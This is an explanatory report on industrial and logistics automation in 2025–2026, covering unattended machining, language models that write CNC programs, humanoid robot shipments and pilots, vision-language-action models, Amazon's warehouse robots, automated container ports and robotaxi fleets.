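Industrial Automation India says FANUC's lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, though people are still needed for maintenance, programming and supervision. *Direct input and output system*, an article about FANUC's continuous manufacturing system, gives the same figure, as 720 hours. The article draws on an interview with Tetsuro Mori, who created the system's material handling, so the number may well be a supplier's account of the system's best performance. A weekend, or about 60 hours, is a safer figure for routine unattended machining.

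Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing is the best-known recent case. *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026) reports that it cost 2.4 billion yuan ($343 million) and has 11 lines. Machines place components on circuit boards, test and reinforce the boards, fit the back covers and check the finished phones. People load components into the placement machines and move assembled phones to the packaging equipment. The lines run around the clock "with minimal human presence", but Duc gives no headcount and relies largely on Xiaomi's statements and photographs.

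Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, claimed in a post quoted by New Atlas (2024) that "100% of the key processes are automated". SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* reports a company figure of 81% automation for the whole production line, and says people still do supervision and maintenance. Both figures can be true because Xiaomi decides which processes count as key. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* says there are no workers on site, which seems inconsistent with the other reports.

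Press reports also give different production speeds. All About Industries repeats the claim of one phone per second, which would be over 31 million a year. New Atlas gives one every three seconds, which matches Xiaomi's stated capacity of about 10 million a year.

Two of the six workshops at Xiaomi's newer appliance factory in Wuhan, die-casting and sheet metal, run without lights, according to RobotDyn's *Xiaomi’s New Factory Operates Smoothly in the Dark*. Casting, pressing and machining suit unattended work because they repeat the same few motions on parts in known positions. People most often remain in assembly and packing.

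### AI models that write machine programs

Programming was the only step in the table that neither pallets nor robots changed, and it is where language models could help most directly. In an early test by Šket and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote better G-code than GPT-3.5 but could handle only simple operations such as drilling, according to *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich, Castanier and colleagues, 2025).

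*GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) tested several models on six tasks. With free-form requests, the two best small models produced correct code about 80% of the time. When the request followed a fixed template, success reached 100% on most tasks. Letting the models look up reference documents worsened the results for free-form requests.

*MillBill* sets a harder test. Each system got a design file, a block of material and a list of cutters, and had to produce complete programs. A simulator then measured how much of the finished surface lay within 0.1 millimetres of the design. An uncut block scores 10.6%.

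| Who plans the job | Surface within 0.1 mm | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| MillBill, with the small open model Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill's geometry software, no language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own code | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own code | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own code (82 parts scored) | 7.9% | 38.99% |

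In MillBill, the language model chooses operations, cutters and speeds, while conventional software computes every path. The second row suggests that the conventional software accounts for nearly all of MillBill's performance. GPT-6 Astra's result is arguably more striking, because the model wrote its own geometry code with a budget of $2 per part and got no feedback from the simulator. MillBill could correct itself twice, and its first attempts scored 95.6%. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than MillBill, 90.2% to 89.3%.

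These scores are averages over surface area, so they don't give the share of parts a customer would accept. One deep gouge can scrap an otherwise perfect part. The simulator also left out clamps, tool wear, vibration and the bending of the cutter, and it didn't check threads. Lee (2026) explains in *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* that a program with flawless geometry can still drive the cutter into a clamp if someone has changed the fixture or the size of the block. Lee therefore wants a separate, non-AI check of every program before the machine runs it. For now, a machinist usually checks the program by running the first part slowly with a hand near the stop button.

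Robot-run laboratories automate experiments in a similar way. Software chooses a trial, robot arms and pumps carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the software chooses the next trial. Gripping is easier than in a workshop because samples come in standard vials and plates. People still refill the chemicals, replace worn parts and deal with spills, so the laboratory can run unattended only until supplies run out or something jams.

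## Humanoid robots and the AI models that drive robots

People working around automated machine tools still clamp parts, clear away chips and pack boxes. Automating these jobs separately would take several special machines. Makers of *humanoid robots* hope to sell one machine that can do them all. A humanoid has a torso, two arms, usually a head, and either legs or a wheeled base. Sales are growing very fast, but there are still far fewer humanoids than robot arms, and most humanoids sold so far do no production work.

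### How many there are

Estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of three. The table compares the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figure with those of five market research firms. Omdia's figure comes from TechNode (2026), and Interact Analysis's comes from *Humanoid robot production surges* by its analyst Wang (2026). The other three firms' figures come from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) and Smart Analytics Global's *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030*. The last two columns add newer figures from Counterpoint Research (2026) and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), which cites Smart Analytics Global.

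| | What it counts | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | Sales of full-size humanoids for commercial use | about 7,000 | – | – |
| Omdia | Shipments | about 13,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint Research | Installations in 2025, shipments in 2026 | 16,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | Shipments | about 16,400 | about 19,100 | – |
| IDC | Shipments | over 18,000 | – | – |
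| Interact Analysis | Production | over 20,000 | – | – |

The IFR's figure is the lowest because it counts only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres that are meant for commercial or professional work outside research and entertainment. This excludes the G1, the main model of the Chinese maker Unitree, which is about 130 centimetres tall.

The differences among the other five are harder to explain. Omdia published its estimate in early January 2026 and seems to have revised part of it since. TechNode gave 4,200 robots for Unitree, but *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) cites Omdia for more than 5,000. Production also exceeds shipments when makers build up stock.

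Counts of sales also leave out robots that a company builds for its own use, such as the Optimus humanoid, which Tesla does not yet sell. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China, for example, include only sales to outside customers, according to an article published by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Counterpoint Research attributed nearly 5% of installations in 2025 to Tesla, which would be about 800 robots. Chan reports that Omdia's figure for Tesla is a few hundred at most.

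Most of the gap between the two firms' figures for the first half of 2026 comes from two makers. Counterpoint Research credits the Shanghai company AgiBot with 9,700 robots and Unitree with more than 7,000, while Smart Analytics Global credits them with 8,400 and 5,900. A Chinese industry body gives a much higher figure, claiming that China alone shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in those six months, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). The article does not define "humanoid", and the figure may include machines that the research firms would not count as humanoids.

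Global shipments of humanoid robots passed 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) ("Global humanoid shipments pass 16,000 in the third quarter, with services the main driver of growth"). That brought Counterpoint's total for the first nine months to more than 38,000. AgiBot's share of the third-quarter total works out at about 4,600 robots, slightly fewer than its quarterly average in the first half. UBTech, based in Shenzhen, shipped about 3,200 robots in the third quarter, up from about 1,000 in the entire first half. IT之家 attributes the jump partly to a new series of lifelike robots for reception desks, guided tours and exhibitions.

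Research firms' figures for AgiBot's shipments (5,168 in 2025, 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and 4,600 in the third quarter) add up to about 19,500. That is close to the 20,000 humanoids AgiBot says it had built by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). This is only a rough check, because the research firms may well get their figures from AgiBot.

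Nobody publishes a count of how many humanoids are in use, but shipments give an upper limit. Counterpoint Research puts shipments at 16,000 in 2025 and 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, and Wang says the industry produced fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The total is about 56,000, roughly 1% of the number of industrial robots. The number in use must be lower, since some humanoids have broken and others are prototypes that their owners have retired.

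Most humanoids are in China. According to Smart Analytics Global, Chinese customers accounted for more than 85% of demand in the first half of 2026, and Chinese makers for more than 97% of supply. In July 2026 the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoids, citing the threat of disruption and cyberattacks, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Sigmalive, *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job*. TechRepublic says the rule generally denies new foreign-made models the approval they need for import or sale. Models already approved can stay on the market.

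### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global disagree much more about how humanoid robots are used than about their numbers. Counterpoint's breakdown by use for the first half of 2026 follows, with descriptions that draw on its earlier article, *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026).

| Use | Share of shipments | What it includes |
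|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance; data production and research | over 60% | Stage shows and event rentals; robots that record training data; laboratories |
| Services and guidance | about 19% | Unstaffed shops, tourism, reception, exhibition halls |
| Manufacturing | 13% | Car, electronics and semiconductor plants |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | Picking and moving goods |

Smart Analytics Global puts more than 70% of shipments in "industrial and commercial applications", up from about 50% a year earlier. TechRepublic mentions manufacturing, logistics, warehousing and "other controlled environments", but does not define "commercial". Even if every service robot counts, the last three rows of the table add up to only 37%, so more than 33 percentage points would have to come from the first row. This is possible because a company that rents out dancing robots is a commercial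 customer, and a centre that records data for factories could be counted as an industrial one.

Counterpoint Research's breakdown is more useful for judging how much physical work humanoids do, and other estimates for 2025 support it. IDC estimated that more than 85% of deployments were in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. Wang found that only about 10% of the robots produced, or roughly 2,000, went to real-world applications, mostly in small trials that depended on subsidies, strategic investors or supply-chain partners. The IFR's figure of 7,000 is higher because the IFR counts robots by their intended use, even if some of them still collect training data.

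Government spending also makes sales a poor measure of how useful humanoids are. Reuters examined nearly 1,000 completed Chinese tenders and found that public bodies spent at least $230 million on humanoids and related items in the first half of 2026, up from $62 million a year earlier.

### How much work they could replace

Counterpoint Research's shares for manufacturing and logistics add up to 18% of 22,000 robots, or about 4,000 sent to factories and warehouses in six months. The number of workers whose output they match depends on their speed, and published figures for speed vary widely.

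UBTech admitted in January 2026 that its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person, according to Jacobs in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Infostart's *Csalódást okoztak a humanoid robotok, de tömegével gyártják őket* (2026) ("Humanoid robots have disappointed, but companies are mass-producing them") says the figure holds only for certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and quality control. In April, an employee at a UBTech training centre in Liuzhou, southern China, gave Reuters a lower figure. Humanoid Guide's *Inside China’s largest humanoid robot training centre* gives a higher one, second-hand, for robots that have gone from such a centre into factories.

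| Productivity compared with a person | Who gave the figure, and for which tasks | Workers that 4,000 robots match per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Liuzhou employee, simple tasks | 800 |
| 30–50% | UBTech, stacking boxes and quality control | 1,200–2,000 |
| 70% | Humanoid Guide, box handling and parts sorting | 2,800 |
| 80% | UBTech's target for 2027 | 3,200 |

These results all assume that every robot works a full shift at a task that suits it. That is unlikely, since an analyst at Counterpoint Research told IT之家 that manufacturing and logistics deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage in the third quarter. Even the highest result is equivalent to fewer people than one large car plant employs.

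UBTech introduced a successor, the Walker S3, on 29 November 2026. The company claims that it adapts to new tasks more than 50% better than its predecessor, according to Kiến Thức's *Robot hình người Walker S3 thay pin trong 30 giây* ("Walker S3 humanoid robot changes its battery in 30 seconds"). Nobody has checked the claim independently, and it gives no new figure for productivity compared with people.

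### What the pilots have done

One of the most detailed records comes from Figure, a Californian company that tested its humanoids at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into welding fixtures in about 1,250 hours of running time over some 11 months. A full-time employee works more hours than that in a year. Conventional robot arms did the welding.

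The figures imply an average of 72 parts an hour, a little over half the robots' target of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robots may have fallen short because they often had to wait for the line. Figure also set a target of no human interventions per shift, but we can't tell from a target how often people stepped in. In August 2026, Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* described a Figure robot at the same plant that moves components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics manager at BMW, said that such robots are "still slower than humans".

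Agility Robotics' Digit, a two-legged robot, moves plastic boxes in a warehouse in Georgia for the logistics company GXO. Agility said in November 2025 that Digit had moved more than 100,000 boxes there. If the count began with the commercial contract in mid-2024, that averages under 300 boxes per working day for the whole site. A person could probably move that many in an hour or two.

Reports from China usually name the customer and the task but not how many hours the robots worked or how often people had to intervene. UBTech's Walkers move, sort and deliver components at Dongfeng Liuzhou Motor, according to Interia GeekWeek's *Jeden robot co 10 minut. Chiny uruchomiły fabrykę, która produkuje je masowo* ("One robot every 10 minutes: China has opened a factory that mass-produces them"). AgiBot's G2 loads machines and does assembly jobs for the electronics maker Longcheer and the car-parts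 maker Joyson. The carmaker Geely, which tested UBTech's robots at its Zeekr plant, told Reuters that robot arms and automated vehicles still "handle all key tasks" on the line. Judging by its public statements, Tesla has not got further with Optimus. Elon Musk told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not yet using the robot to any material extent.

Humanoids in pharmacies give a better idea of what these machines can do without much help. The Chinese maker Galbot has robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen cities. They move on a wheeled base, find the product with cameras and pick it up with a gripper or a suction cup. Galbot told Reuters that each product takes about a minute and that more than 95% of attempts succeed. At that rate, a robot could make about 60 attempts an hour, of which up to three would fail. Most failures are bad grasps, which the robot can presumably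 often retry, so they should do less harm than handing over the wrong medicine.

It isn't known how much of the work in these pilots is teleoperated. The IFR says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and "often require human teleoperation". Wang expects near-term deployments to be mostly semi-autonomous, with fixed rules or a remote operator for some tasks. This makes it hard to tell from a robot's work record what its AI can do, because a person may have been controlling it.

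### How a vision-language-action model drives a robot

A welding arm follows points that a programmer has saved. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) instead works out the movements from camera images and a written instruction. The π0 model, which the American company Physical Intelligence published in 2024, shows how this works:

1. Cameras above the robot and on its wrists take pictures, sensors measure the joint angles, and someone supplies an instruction such as "put the cup in the bin".
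2. A vision-language model processes the pictures and the words. It has already learned from huge numbers of images and captions from the web, so it can connect the word "cup" with the right part of the picture.
3. A smaller network, the *action expert*, turns the result into movements. It begins with random numbers and corrects them in ten small steps, until they form a smooth sequence of 50 joint commands.
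4. Conventional control software drives the motors to each commanded position in turn, up to 50 times a second.
5. After about half a second, the model takes new pictures and plans again, so it can react if the cup has slipped.

The rule for each correction in the third step is

new movements = old movements + 0.1 × correction

The network learns the correction during training, when engineers add random noise to recorded movements and adjust the network until it can predict how to change the noisy movements back into the originals.

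Those recordings mostly come from teleoperation. At the Liuzhou centre, trainers wear headsets that show the robot's view, and the robot copies the motion of their handheld controllers. Reuters reports that a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50. *Do androids dream of domestic feats?* (Hou, 2026) describes a centre in Beijing where nearly 200 people train 100 robots. The analyst Poe Zhao, citing industry estimates, told Reuters that the sector has about 500,000 hours of good training data and needs 100 million. The 100 million figure is a guess, since nobody has yet built a robot with general physical skills and measured how much data it took.

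The lack of data matters because the models adapt poorly. Researchers and executives told Reuters that a robot may learn a task at one workstation and then fail when the object, lighting, angle or surface changes. Precision is another weakness. Jia Baoxiong of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence said the difficulty lies in the last few centimetres of a movement, and sometimes in the last millimetre. A conventional arm avoids both problems because fixtures hold every part in exactly the same place.

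Developers are trying two main remedies. The first is to add a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. Counterpoint Research says this makes robots more robust and lets them learn from fewer examples, but gives no test results.

The second is to let robots learn from their own attempts. Physical Intelligence's π*0.6 (2025) practised tasks while people corrected its mistakes, and a separate network estimated how close each attempt was to success. The company then trained the model to favour actions that had helped. It reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks, and that one robot made espresso for 13 hours. These are the developer's own tests, but they measure how long a robot keeps working and how much it gets done, which a short video can't show.

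### How a language model can direct a robot

A general language model can decide what a humanoid should do next, but it can't keep the robot balanced, because it takes seconds to respond and balance needs corrections many times a second. An engineer writes a set of functions, such as "drive to this point" or "take a picture", and describes each one to the model in text. The model outputs the name of a function and its settings, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next step. This method works with any machine that has suitable functions, including machines built long before the model.

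Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) combines both kinds of model. One model plans the task, looks up information when needed and writes short instructions. A vision-language-action model then turns each instruction into movements. Chinese developers divide the work in a similar way. According to Global Times, the company X-Humanoid says its Tien Kung robot, combined with a language model from the power utility State Grid, can read a work order, find its way to an electrical cabinet and inspect it.

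*Butter-Bench* (2025), by the AI testing company Andon Labs, measured how well language models plan a robot's actions. The robot was a vacuum cleaner with a camera and a laser scanner, and its overall task was to deliver butter to someone in an office. The model had to find the package, work out which bag held the butter, notice when the person had moved, and wait until they had taken the butter. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks on average, while people who controlled the robot through the same functions completed 95%. A version of Gemini made for robots scored lower than the general one.

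In *Project Fetch* (2025), the AI company Anthropic tested how much a language model could help people write software to control a robot. Eight employees without robotics experience formed two teams, and each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with access to the language model Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and reading its sensors, which is also the first obstacle to having an AI direct an unfamiliar machine. Because there were only two teams, differences between their members could partly explain the results.

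The models in both experiments are more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Unitree made the robot in *Project Fetch*. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Unitree also made 67% of the roughly 36,500 robot dogs shipped in 2025, and that robot dog shipments were more than twice those of humanoids. Smart Analytics Global considers robot dogs ahead of humanoids in practical use because they have clearer jobs.

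### Other service robots

Humanoids were a small part of the service robots sold in 2025. The International Federation of Robotics counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold that year. Nearly half, about 117,500, were for transport and logistics. Hospitality robots came second, and most of them guided visitors, provided information or let people attend remotely by video. Cleaning robots, mainly for floors, came third.

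Suppliers also sold about 8,400 surgical robots, 57% more than the year before. In the usual design, a surgeon moves two controls and software turns those movements into much finer ones by the instruments. A surgical team has to prepare the machine, fit the instruments and position the patient.

Sales of consumer robots rose by 37% to 34.2 million in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2024. About 59 million were sold over the two years, more than ten for every industrial robot in use. The butter test showed that a language model can steer a robot vacuum cleaner, but someone had to put the butter on it because a typical household robot has no arm.

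## Warehouses, parcel centres and container ports

Amazon has by far the largest known fleet of logistics robots. It announced on 30 June 2025 that its millionth robot had reached a warehouse in Japan, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026). Amazon's April 2026 letter to shareholders still put the fleet at only "over one million robots", and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) ("Amazon has passed a million robots in its warehouses") also gave more than a million in October.

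### How many logistics robots there are

Amazon had about 750,000 robots in 2023, according to Silicon Canals, so it added roughly 100,000 to 170,000 a year up to mid-2025. The Independent's *Amazon expects to have as many robots as human staff by 2027* reports that the company aims to have as many robots as workers, of whom it has 1.56 million. At the earlier pace, it would reach that number between late 2028 and early 2031.

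It isn't clear whether the million includes robots that Amazon has since scrapped. A "millionth robot" suggests a running total of machines built, but the shareholder letter describes robots in operation. Most of them carry shelves, containers or parcels around more than 300 buildings, according to the trade site BTW Media. A million robots would average about 3,300 per building. Infobae reports that Amazon expects its number of robot arms to more than double in 2026, but gives no starting number.

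Other large operators, such as JD.com in China, Ocado in Britain and Walmart in the United States, run heavily automated warehouses. They variously report numbers of robots, sites or orders, so their figures cannot be added up to give a meaningful total.

A broader but incomplete figure comes from the International Federation of Robotics, whose sample of suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025. That was 21% more than the year before, which implies about 97,000 in 2024. The previous edition, *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), put the 2024 figure slightly higher, at more than half of the 199,000 professional robots sold. These figures probably leave out most of Amazon's machines, since Amazon builds its own, and they include robots that work in factories and hospitals.

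These sales allow a rough estimate of how many warehouses have any mobile robots. Sales in the sample totalled about 215,000 robots in 2024 and 2025. If half went to warehouses, and a typical site took 10 to 20, those robots equipped about 5,000 to 11,000 sites, or 4 to 7% of the world's perhaps 150,000 large warehouses. Including sites equipped earlier might double that share. Between 5 and 15% seems a fair guess, but the site size, the warehouse share and the number of warehouses are all assumptions. Counting small warehouses as well would lower the percentage a lot.

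### One order through an Amazon warehouse

In Amazon's main type of robotic warehouse, goods sit in *pods*, fabric shelves about 2.5 metres tall with many small compartments. A low, wheeled robot called a drive unit slides under a pod, lifts it and carries it to a work station at the edge of the storage area.

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Drive units bring pods; at a few sites, a robot puts goods into them | Check the goods and put most of them into pods |
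| Retrieval | Drive units bring the pods that hold the book and the toothbrush | Remove fallen goods and broken-down robots |
| Picking | Software shows which compartment to open; at a few sites, an arm takes the item out | Take out most items |
| Packing | Some machines make a package to fit the item | Pack many of the orders, especially mixed ones |
| Sorting | Conveyors and arms send each parcel towards the right truck | Deal with jams and damaged parcels |
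| Loading | At some sites, robots take carts of parcels to the dock | Load the truck |

Amazon has automated retrieval more thoroughly than any other step. Drive units find their position from markers on the floor, and central software plans their routes. Staff still have to intervene occasionally. BTW Media describes a 2019 project by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Amazon, which found that when a drive unit breaks down or hits a fallen product, staff may have to close off a much larger area before they can enter safely. The closed lanes then delay other robots.

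Amazon says that robots help with 75% of customer orders. An order counts even if a robot only carried the shelf and people did the picking, checking and packing, so the figure is a poor guide to how much of the work machines do.

Packing is only partly automated. An undated Amazon page lists more than 120 machines that make custom packages in more than 20 American warehouses. A wheeled robot called Proteus moves carts of parcels at the dock. Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that the current version works at 25 American sites and only in dock areas. A new version takes conversational instructions and can work across the whole warehouse floor. It is due in Europe in the first half of 2027, according to Euronext's copy of the report.

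### Why mixed goods are hard to pick

A factory robot can rely on fixtures to put every part in the same place, but items in a pod are not in fixed positions. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues describe pod compartments that typically hold two to eight items, often different products, packed tightly to save space. The item the customer wants may be behind or underneath another. Elastic bands across the front stop items falling out while the pod moves, and a robot has to pull the bands aside before reaching in.

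Gravity also makes it harder for a robot to pick from a shelf than from an open box. When an arm lifts an item out of a box, the other items tend to stay at the bottom. At a shelf, the arm has to pull the item sideways, which can drag out a neighbouring one, and the item it is holding may drop as soon as it leaves the compartment. The warehouse stocks millions of products and new ones keep arriving, so engineers can't program a grip for each.

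Amazon's Vulcan Pick system uses software to examine photographs of the compartments and assign people the requests that look too difficult for it. For the rest, one arm holds back the bands while another grips the item with a suction cup and drops it onto a small conveyor just below the compartment. Amazon designed the system to handle up to 80% of requests.

Park and colleagues report a success rate above 90% over six months and more than 12,000 customer orders, but that rate covers only the items the robot tried to pick. According to BTW Media's account of the detailed results, the station received 6,561 requests from January to March 2025, attempted 5,157 and completed 4,690, or 71.5% of those it received. If the software had sent a fifth of all requests to people before the rest reached the station, the robot would have completed only about 57% of the total.

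BTW Media says the trial station ran for about six hours each weekday, so 12,000 orders in six months works out at about 15 an hour. The robot could presumably go faster, since a test station may spend much of its time waiting for work or for engineers. People are still much faster. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016) put human picking at one item every 5 to 10 seconds, or 360 to 720 an hour.

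Putting goods onto the shelves has gone better. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that Amazon designed to shelve 80% of items. It keeps up to 32 items in a rack and looks for a compartment where one of them will fit. Its gripper has a conveyor belt on each side, which feeds the item in, and a thin metal plank that pushes other goods aside.

| | Vulcan Pick | Amazon's stowing robot | Robin |
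|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Takes goods off shelves | Puts goods on shelves | Moves wrapped parcels |
| Items it should handle | Up to 80% of requests | 80% of items | Parcels |
| Successful attempts | 90.9% | 85.9% | about 98% |
| Speed | about 15 an hour in the trial | 224 an hour | – |
| People's speed at the same task | 360–720 an hour (2016) | 243 an hour | – |

In March 2025 the stowing robot was nearly as fast as people working on the same floor. Of 100,000 attempts, 9.3% failed harmlessly because the robot kept hold of the item and could try again. Another 4.8% caused a defect, most often a dropped item. At 224 items an hour, each robot causes about one defect every five minutes. A person has to deal with dropped and damaged goods, so even a fast robot may not run unattended for long. Hudson and colleagues say wider use will depend mainly on reducing defects.

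If Amazon solved that problem, around 7,000 of these robots could do 80% of the stowing, which is less than 1% of the number of robots it already has. People at Amazon stow items more than 14 billion times a year, and a robot that worked 20 hours a day at the measured speed would stow about 1.6 million items a year.

Amazon says that Vulcan can handle about three quarters of the company's products. The robots work at warehouses in Spokane, Washington, and Hamburg, and Infobae reports that wider use will not begin until 2027. Amazon says another arm, Sparrow, which moves single items between containers, can handle more than 200 million products, though this figure does not show how often it succeeds.

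### Sorting parcels and loading trucks

Machines can handle goods much more easily once they are in a box or a bag. In a typical parcel centre, people unload the trucks and put the parcels on a conveyor. Cameras read the labels. A sorter, often a loop of tilting trays or small belts, then sends each parcel into the chute for its destination. Workers empty the chutes into bags or carts, remove damaged parcels and load the outgoing trucks. Robot statistics usually exclude sorters, although software decides where every parcel goes.

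Robot arms mainly take over separating parcels. Amazon's Robin uses suction cups to pick one parcel out of a pile and place it on a small mobile robot. In 2023 the Robin fleet handled up to 5 million parcels a day. Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model* puts Amazon's deliveries that year at 16.1 million a day, so Robin may have handled almost a third of them, if it picked no parcel more than once.

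A success rate of 98% at that volume would still mean 100,000 failed attempts a day. Some failures are more serious than others. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that a robot picking single items can retry if the item stays where it was, but picking up two at once causes errors later in the process. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that choosing better where to grip led to significantly fewer missed picks in a test with about a million parcels per method.

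Loading a truck is harder than sorting. Parcels of different sizes, weights and strengths arrive in an order the loader doesn't choose. Each has to go where it will support the next ones without being crushed, and a mistake near the floor can bring down the whole stack. The robot must also work in a narrow trailer and back out as the trailer fills. Unloading is easier because the robot only has to remove whatever is within reach. Several companies sell machines that do it. Carts avoid much of the stacking problem but waste space in the truck.

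### Has Amazon needed fewer people?

The widely repeated claim that packages per Amazon worker rose 22-fold between 2016 and 2025 uses an implausibly low figure for 2016. Silicon Canals reports a rise from about 175 packages per worker to nearly 3,870. Amazon had about 341,000 employees at the end of 2016, so 175 packages each would total only 60 million for the year, far too few for a company of its size. Multiplying the 2025 figure by 1.56 million employees gives about 6 billion packages, close to the 5.9 billion that Automated Warehouse reports for Amazon's own delivery arm in 2023.

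The comparison therefore seems to count only packages that Amazon delivered itself. In 2016 Amazon still gave most of its packages to outside carriers. Most of the increase probably comes from Amazon taking over those carriers' work, and very little of it can be credited to robots.

Silicon Canals also reports that Amazon had an average of about 670 workers per warehouse in 2025, the lowest in 16 years. This could reflect automation, but Amazon has also opened many small sites, including more than 85 same-day centres in the United States, which lower the average even if large warehouses cut no jobs.

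Single tasks give better evidence. In the stowing system, one person checks incoming goods and feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour. A person working by hand stows 243. Output per person is about 2.8 times as high with the robots, before counting technicians and the people who pick up dropped goods. IBTimes UK cites online comments from staff who said targets for picking from pods brought by drive units were two or three times those at conventional warehouses. Nobody has independently verified these comments. The same article describes a study by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran that found 40% fewer severe injuries at robotic sites but 77% more non-severe ones, partly because of faster work.

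The gain for a whole warehouse is much smaller. Amazon aims to cut the cost of serving customers at peak times by 25% at its highly automated site in Shreveport, Louisiana, according to BTW Media. The building should still employ 2,500 people when it is fully running, and it needs 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than usual.

Amazon's total workforce grew only from about 1.54 million at the end of 2022 to 1.58 million at the end of 2025, while its robot fleet roughly doubled. The robots seem mostly to have let the company grow without adding many workers. Fortune's *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (2025), which cites internal documents seen by the New York Times, says that automation would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027. An Amazon robotics executive told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 employees today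 would not have fewer in future. Both claims could be true if sales grow fast enough, but the executive has an interest in reassuring workers.

### Automated container terminals

Containers suit machines unusually well. They come in a few standard sizes and have the same fittings at every corner, so one type of gripper can lift nearly all of them. The yard is fenced off, and the terminal knows each container's number and position. A container that arrives by ship at a highly automated terminal goes through these steps:

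1. Workers called lashers climb onto the ship and remove the rods and locks that hold the containers in place.
2. A quay crane lifts the container off. The crane may make part of the movement automatically, but a person in the cab or a control room usually guides the rest.
3. Workers on the quay take the remaining locks off the container's corners, unless the terminal has a machine for this.
4. A driverless vehicle carries the container to the storage yard.
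5. An automatic stacking crane puts it in its place and later brings it back out.
6. The crane lowers it onto a truck, often with a remote operator controlling the last few metres because the driver is nearby.

A *semi-automated* terminal has automatic stacking cranes, but people drive the vehicles that carry containers between the ship and the yard. A *fully automated* terminal also has driverless vehicles, but it still needs people to lash containers and operate cranes.

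The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, counted about 50 automated terminals of both kinds in 2021. Together they had around 4% of the world's container-terminal capacity. More have opened since, including large ones in China and Singapore, so the share is probably higher now. Their share of container traffic may differ from their share of capacity, because some terminals are busier than others.

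Automation mainly reduces the number of drivers a port needs. Every crane and vehicle in a conventional yard needs its own driver, but one remote operator can look after several automated stacking cranes because each needs help only for short periods. The forum found that automated terminals were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Lashing still takes about as many people per container as before, since the rods are heavy, the gaps between containers are narrow and ships differ. An AI system in charge of an automated terminal's planning software could therefore move containers around the yard with few people, but it would need a team of lashers to load or unload a ship.

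## Driverless taxis, trucks and delivery vans

A *robotaxi* is a driverless car that carries passengers on public roads. Unlike the driverless vehicles in a container terminal, which work behind a fence where the same planning software directs nearly everything that moves, robotaxis drive among people whose movements nobody plans. Companies had roughly 13,000 robotaxis in autumn 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier, though some were still in testing or not yet in use.

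### How many robotaxis there are

| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | about 700 | 3,067 | 4,000–4,500 (October 2026) |
| Pony.ai | about 270 | 1,159 | 2,768 (September 2026) |
| WeRide | – | 1,023 (January 2026) | over 2,300 (October 2026) |
| Baidu Apollo Go | – | over 1,000 (May 2025) | 1,400–2,500 (third quarter of 2026, estimate) |
| Tesla | 0 | – | over 1,500 registered in Texas (November 2026) |
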